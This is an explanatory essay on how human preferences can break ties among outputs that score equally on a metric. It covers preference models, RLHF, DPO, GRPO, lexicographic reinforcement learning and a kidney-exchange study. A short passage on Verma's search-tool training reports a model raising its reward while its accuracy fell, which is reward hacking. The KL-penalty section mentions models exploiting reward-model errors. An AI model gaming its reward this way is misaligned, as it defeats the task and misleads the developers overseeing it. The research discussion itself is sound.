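# Using human preferences to choose among equally optimal model outputs

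## What it means for outputs to tie, and how one is selected

Language models and other automated systems often produce several outputs that score equally well on the measure people use to judge them. For example, two programs may pass every test, or two schemes for matching organ donors with patients may serve the same number of people. Someone still has to choose one, and human preferences are an obvious way to do it. Reviewers may find one program easier to read, or doctors may favour the scheme with less travel. Researchers disagree about how much these preferences should count, partly because the word "tie" covers two different situations.

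### Metric ties and value ties

The primary metric, written m, is the measure on which people judge outputs first. For a program it might be the share of tests passed, so that m runs from 0 to 1. The tie set, T, contains every available output that shares the highest value of m:

T = {y : m(y) ≥ m(y′) for every available output y′}

Outputs in T need only be the best available. If a model writes four programs and all four fail every test, all four belong to T, since none has a better score than the others. A preference score, u(y), is a number that rises with how much the people concerned like output y. It may come from their ratings or from a model trained on their choices.

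Two outputs form a metric tie when they have the same score on m. Automatic checkers produce many ties. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes the usual set-up for training on checkable problems, in which a checker gives each response a 1 or a 0. On arithmetic it checks only the final answer, so two solutions that reach the same answer by different routes earn the same reward. On code it runs the program against tests. In *From Absolute to Relative*, Niu, He and colleagues (2026) sampled a group of responses to each problem and tracked the share of groups that contained both right and wrong answers. Late in training that share fell below 40%, so in more than 60% of groups every response had the same score.

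A value tie is a stronger condition, in which two outputs are equal in everything the people concerned care about, whether or not the metric records it. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) uses "tie" in this sense. It distinguishes the features that determine how good a response is from spurious features, which go with better responses in the training data but do not make them better. In one of its experiments, a model recommended hotels. According to *Tie Training Can Make DPO RLHF Trained AIs Generalize Better*, a LessWrong forum post about the work, a hotel's value depended on its price, star rating, amenities and distance from a convention centre, while its street number and lobby size were spurious. Two hotels that match on those first four features are therefore a value tie, even if their street numbers and lobby sizes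 differ.

A tie in reward does not imply a tie in quality, or vice versa. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that DeepSeek trained purely on rule-based rewards for solving problems. It had poor language skills and mixed languages in its answers. A rule that checks only the solution gives the same reward to a correct answer in plain English and one that mixes English and Chinese, though few readers would consider them equally good. DeepSeek addressed the language problems in the full R1 model by adding later stages of training on demonstrations and preferences. Conversely, a program that rounds to four decimal places may fail a test that expects five, yet be as good as a program that passes if nobody needs the fifth place.

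How to treat a preference between tied outputs depends on the kind of tie. Suppose reviewers prefer program B to program A, and both pass every test. If A and B are only a metric tie, the preference may carry information about quality that the tests missed, and discarding it would lose that information. If they are also a value tie, the reviewers favoured B because of noise or a spurious feature, and a model trained on their choice may learn to favour that feature.

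If two outputs on a Pareto front have different scores, each is better than the other on some metric, so they are unranked rather than tied. *Automatic Discovery of Optimal Meta-Solvers via Multi-Objective Optimization* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares methods for solving equations on several criteria, including running time, error and memory. It keeps each method that no other method dominates, meaning that no other is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. A user's preference function, such as a weighted sum of the criteria, then determines which method is chosen from the front. Unlike a choice within T, which leaves the score on the primary metric unchanged, this choice trades one metric against another.

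### Where selection can happen

The simplest method is for a person to pick one from a list of finished outputs. Engineers already do this when they have no formula for what they want. *Sequential Preference-Based Optimization* (Dewancker, Bauer and McCourt, 2018) presents a software package that shows a user pairs of configurations, for example of a motion-planning system, and uses the answers to narrow the search for the best one. The user can also report that two configurations are equally good, an option that most later systems for language models dropped.

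People cannot read a hundred candidate programs for every request, but a reward model, trained on human comparisons to give each output a preference score, can choose for them. In best-of-n sampling, the system samples n outputs, scores each and returns the one with the highest score. To respect the primary metric, it can first discard everything outside T. *DARC* (2026) proposes a two-step rule of this kind. It treats candidates as tied if their estimated value is within a small tolerance of the best, then uses an estimate of disagreement to choose among them.

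Picking from a list and best-of-n sampling leave the model unchanged, but training makes it produce some outputs more often and others less often. Much of the selection has therefore happened before any user asks for anything. Unlike someone picking from a list, who sees the alternatives, a user of a trained model may never learn that a different, equally correct program was possible.

### From comparisons to training

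Training on preferences usually starts from pairwise comparison, in which an annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. In their running example, two models answer a question about who the South African president is. One names Jacob Zuma, but the annotator prefers the other, which names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change. Annotators of language-model data generally have to pick a winner because their guidelines typically exclude ties, according to *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024).

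The Bradley-Terry model turns such choices into scores. It gives each output a number and derives the chance of winning from the difference between two numbers:

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(u(y) − u(y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z))

Two outputs with equal scores each win half the time, and an output that leads by 0.3 wins about 57% of the time. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so comparisons cannot determine their absolute level. Adding ten to every score would leave the predicted choices unchanged.

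A reward model applies the Bradley-Terry formula to text. Developers often take a pretrained language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and train the whole model to maximize the probability the formula gives to the annotators' choices. The reward model can then score outputs that no one has compared, which makes it useful for training but also makes its mistakes hard to notice.

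In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fine-tune a language model on demonstrations of good answers and fit a reward model to human comparisons of responses. They then let the language model generate responses and adjust it to make those with high reward more likely.

Left to chase reward alone, the language model may drift into odd text that happens to exploit errors in the reward model. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the trained model's probabilities, π, have moved from those of a reference model, π_ref, the model from which training started. The quantity to maximise becomes

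average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where a larger β holds the model closer to its starting point. For a given prompt, this objective has an exact solution, in which π(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β), with r(y) the reward of output y; it follows that outputs with equal reward keep the relative probabilities they had in the reference model.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) inverts that solution to express the reward difference between two outputs in terms of the best π, as β times the difference between their values of log(π/π_ref). Developers can put this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula and fit the language model directly to the comparisons, with no separate reward model or reinforcement learning. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, reported results similar to or better than those of existing RLHF algorithms. But DPO and RLHF are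 not interchangeable. Zeng and colleagues reproduce a small example with three possible answers, in which the only comparison ranks the first above the second and the reference model never produces the third. RLHF puts all the probability on the first answer, whereas the DPO loss is equally low if some of the probability goes to the third.

Where a checker exists, developers can skip preferences and use the metric as the reward. A common algorithm for this, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several responses to one problem and calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. *Probe with Participation Trophies* gives an example in which four responses with rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0 have advantages of 1, −1, 1 and −1. The two correct responses have the same advantage, however different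 they are. If all four are correct, every advantage is zero, and the reward provides no signal for updating the model. Choosing a particular member of a tie set therefore requires a criterion other than the metric.

### Four programs

Suppose a model writes four programs for the same task. The developers have 20 tests, and reviewers have given each program a preference score.

| Program | Tests passed | m | u |
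|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 of 20 | 1 | 0.2 |
| B | 20 of 20 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | 20 of 20 | 1 | 0.3 |
| D | 19 of 20 | 0.95 | 0.9 |

The tie set is {A, B, C}. The reviewers like D best by a wide margin, and D fails a test.

Strict priority, also called lexicographic ordering, uses preference only to choose between outputs tied on the primary metric. The rule excludes D, however large its lead with the reviewers, and then selects B, which has the highest u among the remaining outputs.

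Another rule adds the two numbers, with a weight w on preference, and selects the output with the largest m + w × u. It never selects A or C, because B matches them on tests and scores higher on preference. B's total is 1 + 0.5w, and D's is 0.95 + 0.9w. D scores 0.05 lower on the metric and 0.4 higher on preference, so the totals are equal when w = 0.05/0.4 = 0.125. Below that weight, the rule selects B, as strict priority does. Above it, the rule selects D, so the developers ship a program that fails a test.

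The remaining option is to give A, B and C a probability of one third each, and D zero. This lowers the average preference score from 0.5 under strict priority to about 0.33. The drop is a loss if the reviewers' scores measure something real, but not if the reviewers favoured B only because it has longer comments, and longer comments help nobody. The table doesn't show which is the case.

### Three views and what divides them

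Each of these rules has defenders. Tripathi, Cao and Hayes argue in *Preference is a Tie-Breaker, A New Definition for Reinforcement Learning*, a research poster on robots that work with people, that preferences should only break ties. By their definition, a preference can exist only among options with equal expected reward, because otherwise the task determines the right choice. Niu and colleagues combine preference with the metric in one reward by adding a bounded bonus for a response's rank to its correctness score. Moya and colleagues want tied outputs left equal, and propose training on tied pairs so that the model learns to favour neither. These last two proposals conflict less often than their shared use of the word "tie" suggests, because Moya and colleagues are concerned with value ties, while Niu and colleagues set out to break metric ties.

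How far the views really conflict, and which of them fits a given case, depends on four questions.

- Are outputs with the same score really equal? Breaking a tie by preference makes most sense if the metric has missed something, and strict priority makes most sense if the gap between B and D is real.
- Do human preferences single out a best output? The scores in the table assume that the reviewers agree, and that each of them has a ranking to report.
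- Can preference data and reward models tell tied outputs apart? A real preference for B is of little use if the comparisons or the reward model trained on them pick up the length of the comments instead.
- What does training do to ties that nobody breaks on purpose? Giving A, B and C a third each is easy to write in a table, but a trained model may not end up there just because its developers expressed no preference.

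## The case for using preferences only to break ties

People who would use preferences only to break ties assume that a task already determines most choices. If one route across a warehouse earns more of the task's own reward than any other, a robot should take it, and a supervisor who favours a different route is wrong about the task. For this reason, Tripathi and colleagues allow preferences only between options with equal expected reward. They work in reinforcement learning, where a reward function assigns numbers to a system's actions and the best behaviour has the highest expected total.

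### What counts as a preference

People often choose options that score worse, so the definition has to account for them. Tripathi and colleagues do this with a second reward function, R_Human, which represents the task as the person sees it and is inferred from the person's behaviour. They assume that someone who picks an option with slightly less true reward than another sees the two as equivalent, as many people would see $1,000,000 and $1,000,001.

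They then distinguish three cases. In the identical case, R_Human agrees with the true reward, so the robot can adapt to the person. In the admissible case, the two rewards differ, but the person's behaviour still meets a baseline for success, so the robot can adapt to it too. In the inadmissible case, the behaviour falls below the baseline, so the robot should not adapt.

In the master's thesis *Breaking the Tie*, Tripathi (2023) credits the definition to earlier work by Cao and Hayes and explains it with two coffee shops. The shops are on equally long routes to work and sell the same things at the same prices, but one plays loud music. A commuter who wants a calm morning goes to the quiet one, using a preference to break the tie. If the quiet shop is slightly further away, Tripathi says that the commuter perceives the routes as equal. That description isn't believable for a very long detour,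 so the definition needs a threshold, δ, beyond which a choice no longer counts as breaking a tie.

Tripathi derives δ from the performance of the best policy, where a policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. In an environment with some randomness, even the best policy's returns vary from run to run. Tripathi runs it many times, finds the range that contains 95% of its returns, and accepts a user's policy where its returns fall within that range. In a small grid game, a user who reached the goal, worth 20 points, but missed a 1-point bonus was within the range. A user who ended on a square with a 3-point penalty was outside it. A third user, who took a longer path, was partly within it, so Tripathi kept only the acceptable part of that behaviour. Because these demonstrations were made for the test, they show that the method can separate clear cases, but not how often real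 people's choices fall near the edge of the range.

This threshold, δ, depends on how random the environment is, which has little to do with how much reward a person could reasonably give up. Without any randomness, every run of the best policy would earn the same reward and δ would be zero.

I think the argument depends mostly on the baseline, since any choice can count as a tie in the chooser's own reward function. The reviewers who liked program D, which failed one of 20 tests, either were mistaken or considered 19 passes as good as 20. The definition doesn't settle which, and a developer still has to decide whether that failure is acceptable.

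### Optimizing in two stages

Strict priority doesn't require anyone to accept this definition. A developer can implement it in two stages:

1. Find the best available score on the primary metric, Q = max m(y).
2. Among the outputs with m(y) ≥ Q, choose the one with the highest preference score, u(y).

The second stage cannot worsen the metric, because the first stage makes the metric's best value a constraint. Nobody has to decide how many failed tests a more readable program is worth. When the second stage picks from a list, only the order of the preference scores matters, so doubling all of them would not change the result. A weighted sum would require a meaningful way to compare preference scores with metric values.

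The procedure also works when there are too many outputs to list, as long as an algorithm can search them under a constraint. Kidney exchange is an example.

### The kidney exchange study

A patient who needs a kidney may have a relative who is willing to donate but medically incompatible. A kidney exchange lets such patient-donor pairs trade donors. If the first donor can give to the second patient and the second donor to the first patient, both patients get a transplant. Cycles of more than two pairs are possible, but exchanges limit their length because all the operations in a cycle must happen at once, so that no donor can back out after their own patient has received a kidney. Finding the set of cycles that helps the most patients is computationally hard.

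*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple example of a tie. One pair has a patient with blood type A and a donor with type B. Two other pairs each have a patient with type B and a donor with type A. The first pair can trade with either of them, and in both cases two patients get kidneys and one patient with type B goes without. The exchange has to break the tie somehow, and if it doesn't choose a rule for this, the standard algorithm picks a solution depending on details of the software.

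Freedman and colleagues wanted to break ties using people's moral judgments, which they collected through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. They first asked 100 people to name four patient attributes that a kidney policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Age was named 80 times as something to consider and 10 times as something to exclude. The counts were 53 and 5 for health-related behaviour, such as diet and drug use, and 44 and 9 for general health. The researchers kept only these three because the next attribute, having dependents, was named just 18 times as something to consider. The instructions had mentioned age as an example, which probably raised its count.

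They then gave each attribute two possible values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problems or skin cancer in remission. This made eight profiles and 28 possible pairs. For each pair, a new group of 289 people chose which patient should receive a single kidney, for a total of 8,092 comparisons.

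The researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model to these choices, using positive scores p, so that profile i beats profile j with probability p_i/(p_i + p_j). This is equivalent to the earlier formula with u = log p. The table gives the scores and a second set of weights, which the researchers later used to test whether anything besides the ranking mattered.

| Patient profile | Bradley-Terry score | Ranking-only weight |
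|---|---|---|
| 30, rarely drinks, healthy | 1 | 1 |
| 30, rarely drinks, cancer in remission | 0.236 | 0.999 |
| 30, drinks heavily, healthy | 0.103 | 0.998 |
| 70, rarely drinks, healthy | 0.070 | 0.997 |
| 30, drinks heavily, cancer in remission | 0.036 | 0.996 |
| 70, rarely drinks, cancer in remission | 0.024 | 0.995 |
| 70, drinks heavily, healthy | 0.011 | 0.994 |
| 70, drinks heavily, cancer in remission | 0.003 | 0.993 |

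Their algorithm solves two integer programs, which are optimization problems with whole-number variables. Here each variable is 1 if the solution uses a particular cycle and 0 if it doesn't. The first program finds Q, the largest number of patients who can be in a valid set of trades. The second one chooses the trades again:

maximize the sum of the matched patients' scores, subject to number of patients matched ≥ Q

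If a three-way trade conflicts with a two-way trade and no other trades are possible, the algorithm always picks the three-way trade, whoever the patients are.

Freedman and colleagues used the preference scores only to break ties because they had only asked people to choose between two patients for one kidney. Nobody had said whether two patients with one profile should come before three with another, so the researchers thought it inappropriate to use the scores for such decisions.

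This caution makes sense given what the scores mean. The top profile scores 1 and the next scores 0.236, so the model predicts that the top profile will win about 81% of comparisons between the two. The researchers point out that this doesn't make saving the first patient more than four times as important. If an exchange dropped the constraint and added up scores instead, one patient with the top profile would outweigh seven patients, one from each of the other profiles, because their scores total only 0.48. I doubt that many respondents would have accepted that trade.

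### What the tie-break changed

Freedman and colleagues tested the new rule by simulating an exchange in which pairs entered and left each day. An algorithm matched the compatible pairs, and each match went ahead with a probability of 0.5, because many real matches fall through for medical or logistical reasons. They ran 20 five-year simulations with the standard algorithm, which breaks ties arbitrarily, and with their own.

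The standard algorithm and the new one, which breaks ties by preference, both matched about 61.7% of pairs. The standard algorithm matched patients with every profile at about that rate, while the new one matched patients with the top profile nearly twice as often as those with the bottom profile.

Most of that effect fell on pairs with hard-to-match blood types, in which the patient has type O and needs a type O donor, or the donor has type AB and can give only to a type AB patient. Among these pairs, a high score substantially raised the chance of a match and a low score reduced it. The two algorithms matched other pairs at roughly equal rates. A rule that only breaks ties could therefore matter a great deal to a 70-year-old heavy drinker with type O blood.

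When the researchers replaced the Bradley-Terry scores with the ranking-only weights, the algorithm matched each profile at almost the same rate as before. This is reassuring because the sizes of the gaps between the original scores are hard to interpret. But the ranking alone doesn't determine every choice, because the second program adds scores across patients. Suppose one solution includes a patient from the top of the table and one from the bottom, and another includes two from the second row. The first solution has the higher total under the original scores (1.003 to 0.472), but the second has the higher total under the ranking-only weights (1.998 to 1.993). Such conflicts evidently made little difference in the simulations.

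The study was a proof of concept, and Freedman and colleagues do not recommend using these weights in a real exchange. For that, they would want patients, donors, surgeons and others to help set the weights. They also note that people's moral judgments conflict.

### Ties in a sequence of decisions

The algorithm did not guarantee that the two totals would be so close. It matches as many patients as possible each day, but the choice of patients affects who is still waiting the next day.

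Suppose that pair P can trade today with either Y or Z, and the preference scores favour Z. Tomorrow a new pair, W, will arrive that can trade only with Z. If the exchange chooses Y today, W can trade with Z tomorrow and four patients receive kidneys over the two days, but if it chooses Z today, only two do. Both choices give the same number of transplants today, but they differ in the number over time, which is presumably what the exchange is trying to maximise.

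One solution is to apply strict priority to the long-run total. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) developed algorithms that do this for systems that make a sequence of decisions, using several reward functions ranked by priority. Let J₁(π) be the expected total of the first reward under policy π, discounted by a factor γ per time step, and let J₂(π) be the same for the second reward. A policy is lexicographically optimal if it maximizes J₁ and, among the policies that do so, maximizes J₂, and so on down the list. For a kidney exchange, J₁ could count transplants over several years and J₂ add up the priority scores.

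One family of their algorithms estimates how much of each reward every available action will bring in the long run. It discards any action whose estimate for the first reward is below the best by more than a tolerance, τ. It repeats this with the remaining actions for each later reward in turn, then picks at random from those left. The tolerance is necessary because learned estimates are noisy. Two actions that truly tie on the first reward will almost never have identical estimates, so without a tolerance the noise would break the tie before the second reward could.

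The other family adjusts the policy directly. Once the policy has reached a level k₁ on the first objective, K₁, the algorithm solves

maximize K₂, subject to K₁ ≥ k₁ − τ

where τ shrinks towards zero during training. This has the same form as the second integer program in the kidney study.

Skalse and colleagues proved that the first family converges to a lexicographically optimal policy under certain conditions. One is that the tolerance τ must be smaller than the smallest gap between the true values of any two actions. They call this condition "quite strong", since nobody can generally know that gap in advance. As printed, it also covers actions with exactly equal values, which no positive τ could satisfy, so it presumably should apply only to unequal ones. For any other tolerance, they proved only that the eventual loss on the first reward is at most τ/(1 − γ). With τ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99,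 that allows a loss of 1, or 100 times the tolerance for a single decision.

Experiments by Skalse and colleagues show that putting safety first in the objective does not ensure safe behaviour. In a simulation of a busy road junction, the first priority was to avoid collisions and the second was to reach the destination. All the algorithms did about as badly on collisions as a driver acting at random, but they still got better at reaching the destination, which the researchers call failing gracefully. In a grid world with unsafe squares, by contrast, one of their algorithms was the safest of all those tested but never earned any reward.

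Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, studied a method that ignores improvements in a higher-priority objective once it passes a threshold. They found that it can fail when the first objective is to reach a goal and the others measure the quality of the route, even though this is a natural use for tie-breaking, since many routes may reach the same goal. They also report that methods that let a policy fall slightly short of the best usually keep their guarantees only when the shortfall is too small to leave room for users' preferences.

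*LPPG-RL* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) avoids tuning thresholds by changing the training step. It calculates the direction in which to move the policy's parameters to improve the lowest-priority objective fastest, then finds the nearest direction that, for a small enough step, would not reduce any higher-priority objective. The method did better than two earlier ones, but only on variants of a two-dimensional navigation task, which is very different from training a language model.

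### Can one reward express strict priority?

A single reward would be much simpler to use than any of these algorithms, but Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) explain in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* why one number is not enough in general. Standard expected utility theory assumes continuity, meaning that if someone prefers p to q and q to r, some gamble between p and r must be exactly as good as q. Strict priority violates this assumption. If safety comes first, even a tiny increase in the chance of an accident outweighs any gain in the second objective, so no gamble with a chance of an accident can be as good as a safe option.

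Optimal policies remain well behaved when continuity is dropped. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that, in finite problems with discounting, a single policy that never randomizes is optimal from every starting state. The more common approach of maximizing one reward while keeping another above a fixed limit has no such guarantee. It also requires someone to set the limit, whereas with strict priority a designer can aim for the safest achievable policy without knowing beforehand how safe that is.

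For a single decision with finitely many options, however, one number can be enough. A kidney exchange with 100 patients, each with a preference score of at most 1, could add one thousandth of the total preference score to the number of transplants. Preferences would then add at most 0.1, so they could never outweigh a transplant. Shakerinava and colleagues allow that a simple reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed.

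Such a reward is easy to get wrong. *EvoIdeator* (2026) describes training a language model to produce scientific ideas with a reward it calls lexicographic, based on a checklist of five primary and four secondary items. If an idea meets at least four primary items, the reward is the number of primary items it meets. Otherwise, the reward is the number of items it meets on the whole list. Two ideas that meet all five primary items therefore tie, however much they differ on the secondary ones. Under the published formula, an idea that meets three primary items and all four secondary ones also gets 7, while an idea that meets every primary item gets 5. Strict priority would rank the second idea higher. Adding a fifth of a point to the primary total for each secondary item met would fix both problems, and some developers use capped bonuses of this kind to train language models.

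### Are exact ties too rare to matter?

The main objection to strict priority is that exact ties may almost never occur. If the primary metric is running time, a program that takes 412 milliseconds beats one that takes 413, even if every reviewer finds the slower one far easier to read. More precise timing would separate even programs that both appear to take 412 milliseconds, so preferences would never decide anything. Shakerinava and colleagues concede that strict priority suits only objectives that people would not trade off against each other, and that such cases may be less common in practice. Treating small differences as ties would let preferences decide more often, but someone would have to choose the threshold.

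Defenders can reply that many metrics are much coarser than running time. A kidney exchange counts whole patients, and many patient-donor pairs have the same combination of blood types. Pass-or-fail checkers are coarser still, and they left most groups of responses tied late in Niu and colleagues' training runs. Ties are common in such problems, and in the kidney simulations, breaking them can nearly double one patient's chances relative to another's.

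I find this reply convincing up to a point, but pass-or-fail metrics produce so many ties because they record so little. Someone who lets reviewers choose between two passing programs presumably thinks the reviewers can see some of what the tests missed. It is then hard to explain why the reviewers' opinion should be ignored as soon as one program fails a single minor test.

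## The case for combining preferences and the metric in one reward

Supporters of a combined reward think that program D should sometimes win. The one test it fails may cover a case no user will ever encounter, and the reviewers may like D because a colleague could still repair it in five years. Developers write tests to find out whether a program is good, so someone who rejects D over a single test is treating the tests as the goal.

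A metric can even mismeasure its target. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) tested one automatic checker that recognized only about 10% of the correct answers to a set of hard-to-check mathematics problems.

People who build models also deliberately accept a lower score on the metric. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). On AIME, a difficult competition for school students, their method cut the share of answers over the limit from 71.3% to 0.1%, while accuracy fell from 63.7% to 56.9%. A user who pays for every token might gladly accept the lower accuracy, but a rule that always put accuracy first would forbid it, however large the saving.

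GRPO and similar algorithms also give developers a practical reason to combine preferences and the metric. They multiply each response's contribution to the update by one number, its advantage, so that number has to reflect everything the developers care about.

This doesn't quite mean that training needs a single reward. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2025), in *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning*, turn the metric into preferences instead. Their algorithm estimates the long-run reward of two actions, records the better one as the winner, and can train on these artificial comparisons in the same way as on human ones. It models the probability that action a beats action a′ as

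π(a)^α / (π(a)^α + π(a′)^α)

where π is the probability the policy gives to an action and α is a positive constant. But the mixture of comparisons still sets an exchange rate between metric and preference. If three comparisons in four favour B because of its tests and one favours D because reviewers like it, the best fit with α = 1 makes B three times as likely as D. Khorasani and colleagues tested the method on simulated control tasks and a grid world, so it is unclear how well it would work for language models.

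### Adding the two scores

Most developers who want a single reward start with a weighted sum:

r(y) = m(y) + w × u(y)

The weight w sets how much of the metric a unit of preference is worth. At w = 0.125, the reviewers' preference for D over B exactly makes up for the failed test. Comparisons between programs that all pass every test cannot show whether that weight is right. To find out, developers would have to ask reviewers to compare pairs like B and D with the test results visible. Freedman and colleagues lacked the equivalent data for kidneys.

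Adding scores can also create new ties. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and an answer within the length limit earns another. A correct answer that is too long and a wrong answer within the limit both get 1, so GRPO treats them as equally good. In *ReCal*, Yu, Tong and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem in training a model to pass questions on to other models. Very different behaviour can produce the same improvement in the total, so the total does not show which decision helped. *BalCapRL* (2026), on training models to caption images, proves more generally that once rewards are combined in any weighted sum, normalizing the total within a group cannot recover the trade-offs between them.

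Liu and colleagues normalize each reward separately within the group and then add the results, which preserves more of these differences, but not all of them. In one of their examples, two answers earn only the first reward and a third earns only the second. The two sets of normalized scores are exact opposites, so they cancel out unless the weights differ, although Liu and colleagues say that their method would give these answers non-zero advantages.

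Changing the weights can have little effect. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a reward for correctness and a reward for staying within 4,000 tokens. To prioritize correctness, they lowered the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 and then 0.5. On AIME, the share of overlong answers changed by less than half a percentage point with GRPO and by at most 1.3 points with their own method. Only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference. They argue that a model learns the easier objective first, almost regardless of its weight, and that writing less is easier than solving harder problems. *Decomposer* (2026), on training a model to turn music into programs, adds that a reward that varies a lot within a group can dominate the sum even when the other rewards have substantial weights.

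A model can also raise its total reward while getting worse at the task. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) trained a model to answer questions with a search tool. The reward added points for correctness and for using the retrieved text, and subtracted points for excessive, repeated or malformed searches. Between steps 500 and 1,000, the training score rose to about 0.50, but the share of exactly right answers on held-out questions fell from about 26.8% to 19.9%. The model could earn points for using the retrieved text and avoid the search penalties even when its answer was wrong.

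### Paying for preference only when the answer is correct

A gate closes that loophole by paying for preference only above a threshold, t, on the metric:

r(y) = m(y) + w × u(y) if m(y) ≥ t, and r(y) = m(y) otherwise

With t = 1, program D earns a reward of 0.95 at any weight w because the reviewers' liking for it no longer counts, while B earns 1 + 0.5w.

Liu and colleagues tested giving the length reward only to correct answers. With their method, this restriction raised accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7% and the share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%. With ordinary GRPO, it also raised accuracy on AIME, but lowered it on three of the other four benchmarks and left the fourth unchanged. The restriction evidently works well only with a suitable training algorithm.

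They used the same idea for code, with the share of tests passed as the metric and a length reward only for programs that passed every test. On one set of programming problems, GRPO with this reward raised the average share of tests passed from 28.1% to 67.2% and cut the share of overlong responses from 73.9% to 5.2%. They did not test a version that gave the length reward to all programs, so we can't tell how much of these gains came from limiting it to programs that passed.

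Verma prefers a gate that opens gradually. Let F be the overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer, from 0 to 1, and let a be the total of the other rewards and penalties. The reward is then

r = F + F × σ(F) × a

The multiplier on a is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 at F = 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer, so a nearly correct answer earns some credit for good behaviour. Verma reports that the gate stopped the model from gaming the reward. The evidence comes from one person's training runs, and a later run without the gate got worse but did not collapse.

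One drawback of a gate is that it blocks penalties as well as rewards, so under Verma's formula a wrong answer scores the same after two searches as after twenty. Another is that preference has no influence if no output reaches the threshold. If four programs each pass 19 tests, strict priority would pick the one reviewers like best, but a gate set at 20 leaves them tied. Verma warns that on a very hard task almost every attempt may fall below the gate, so the model never learns the behaviour that the extra rewards were supposed to teach.

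### Capping the bonus

Developers can instead let preference count everywhere but limit its size:

r(y) = m(y) + b(y), with 0 ≤ b(y) ≤ c

Tao and colleagues use a version with two bands. They rescale the reward model's scores to run from −α to α for answers the checker rejected, and from 1 − β to 1 + β for answers it accepted. With α and β both at 0.1, the best rejected answer gets 0.1 and the worst accepted one gets 0.9. But their formula allows α and β to be as large as 1, and if the two add up to more than 1, the bands overlap and a rejected answer can score higher than an accepted one.

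They report that simply blending the two signals made training unstable, but the bands worked well. On hard-to-check mathematics problems, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 66.3 with the combined reward, 57.1 with the checker alone and 54.6 with the reward model alone.

This is good evidence for using both signals, but much of the original argument for combining them doesn't apply to a capped bonus. If the checker wrongly rejects a correct answer, the reward model can raise it above other rejected answers but not above an accepted one. Someone who distrusts the metric enough to let D beat B needs a reward that can reverse the metric's order, which a small cap is meant to prevent.

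One argument for a cap comes from how reward models learn. When annotators always prefer the same answer in a pair, the Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as the gap between the two scores grows, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. Disagreement among annotators limits the gap. If 70% of them prefer one answer, the best-fitting difference is about 0.85. Niu and colleagues point out that this training can produce extreme scores, and that one extreme score shifts the average for its whole group, so they keep only the order of the scores.

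### How RLRR trains on tied answers

Niu and colleagues' method, reinforcement learning with relative rewards (RLRR), combines a strict order with a capped bonus. For each mathematics or logic problem:

1. The model writes eight answers, and a checker gives each one a 1 or a 0.
2. A ranking model, which compares four answers at a time, puts each set of four in order.
3. The algorithm sorts all eight answers. Correct answers come first. Among these, shorter answers come before longer ones, in bands of 2,048 tokens, and the ranking model's order decides within a band.
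4. Each answer's reward is its score from the checker plus a bonus that depends on its rank.
5. The algorithm turns the rewards into advantages, limits some of them and updates the model.

Length therefore has strict priority over the ranking model's judgement. A correct answer of 2,000 tokens ranks above one of 2,100, even if the ranking model rates the longer one much higher. The ranking model also never compares answers from different sets of four, so the second-best answer in a strong set can rank below the best answer in a weak one.

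An answer of rank r receives a bonus of

0.1 × tanh(r_max/r − 1)

where r_max is the lowest rank, here 8, and tanh is a function that rises from 0 and levels off just below 1. The table shows the bonus for four of the ranks, with the advantages that follow when all eight answers are correct.

| Rank | Bonus | Advantage | Advantage after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1000 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| 2 | 0.0995 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
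| 4 | 0.0762 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 8 | 0 | −1.58 | −0.001 |

The formula barely separates the best answer from the second best. It mostly favours the top half of the group over the bottom half, so it is a weak way to choose one of several equally optimal outputs.

Without the bonus, every advantage in this group would be zero and ordinary GRPO would learn nothing from it. (The standard deviation would also be zero, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator.) Niu and colleagues estimate that 48% of the training data was useful over 100 steps with a rule-based checker, compared with all of it under RLRR.

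With the bonus, the eight rewards run from 1 to 1.1, with a standard deviation of about 0.037. Dividing by such a small number makes the advantages as large as those in any other group, and the advantages of ranks 1 and 4 differ by 0.64. If four answers were correct and four wrong, the standard deviation would be about 0.53, and the same bonuses would produce a difference of only 0.04.

The size of the bonus makes no difference when every answer is correct. A maximum bonus of 0.001 instead of 0.1 would shrink the differences between rewards and their standard deviation by the same factor, leaving the advantages unchanged. For the same reason, giving brevity a low weight in a weighted sum does not always reduce its influence. If every answer to a problem is wrong and some are short, GRPO rewards the short ones as strongly at a weight of 0.25 as at a weight of 1, unless developers filter out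 such groups.

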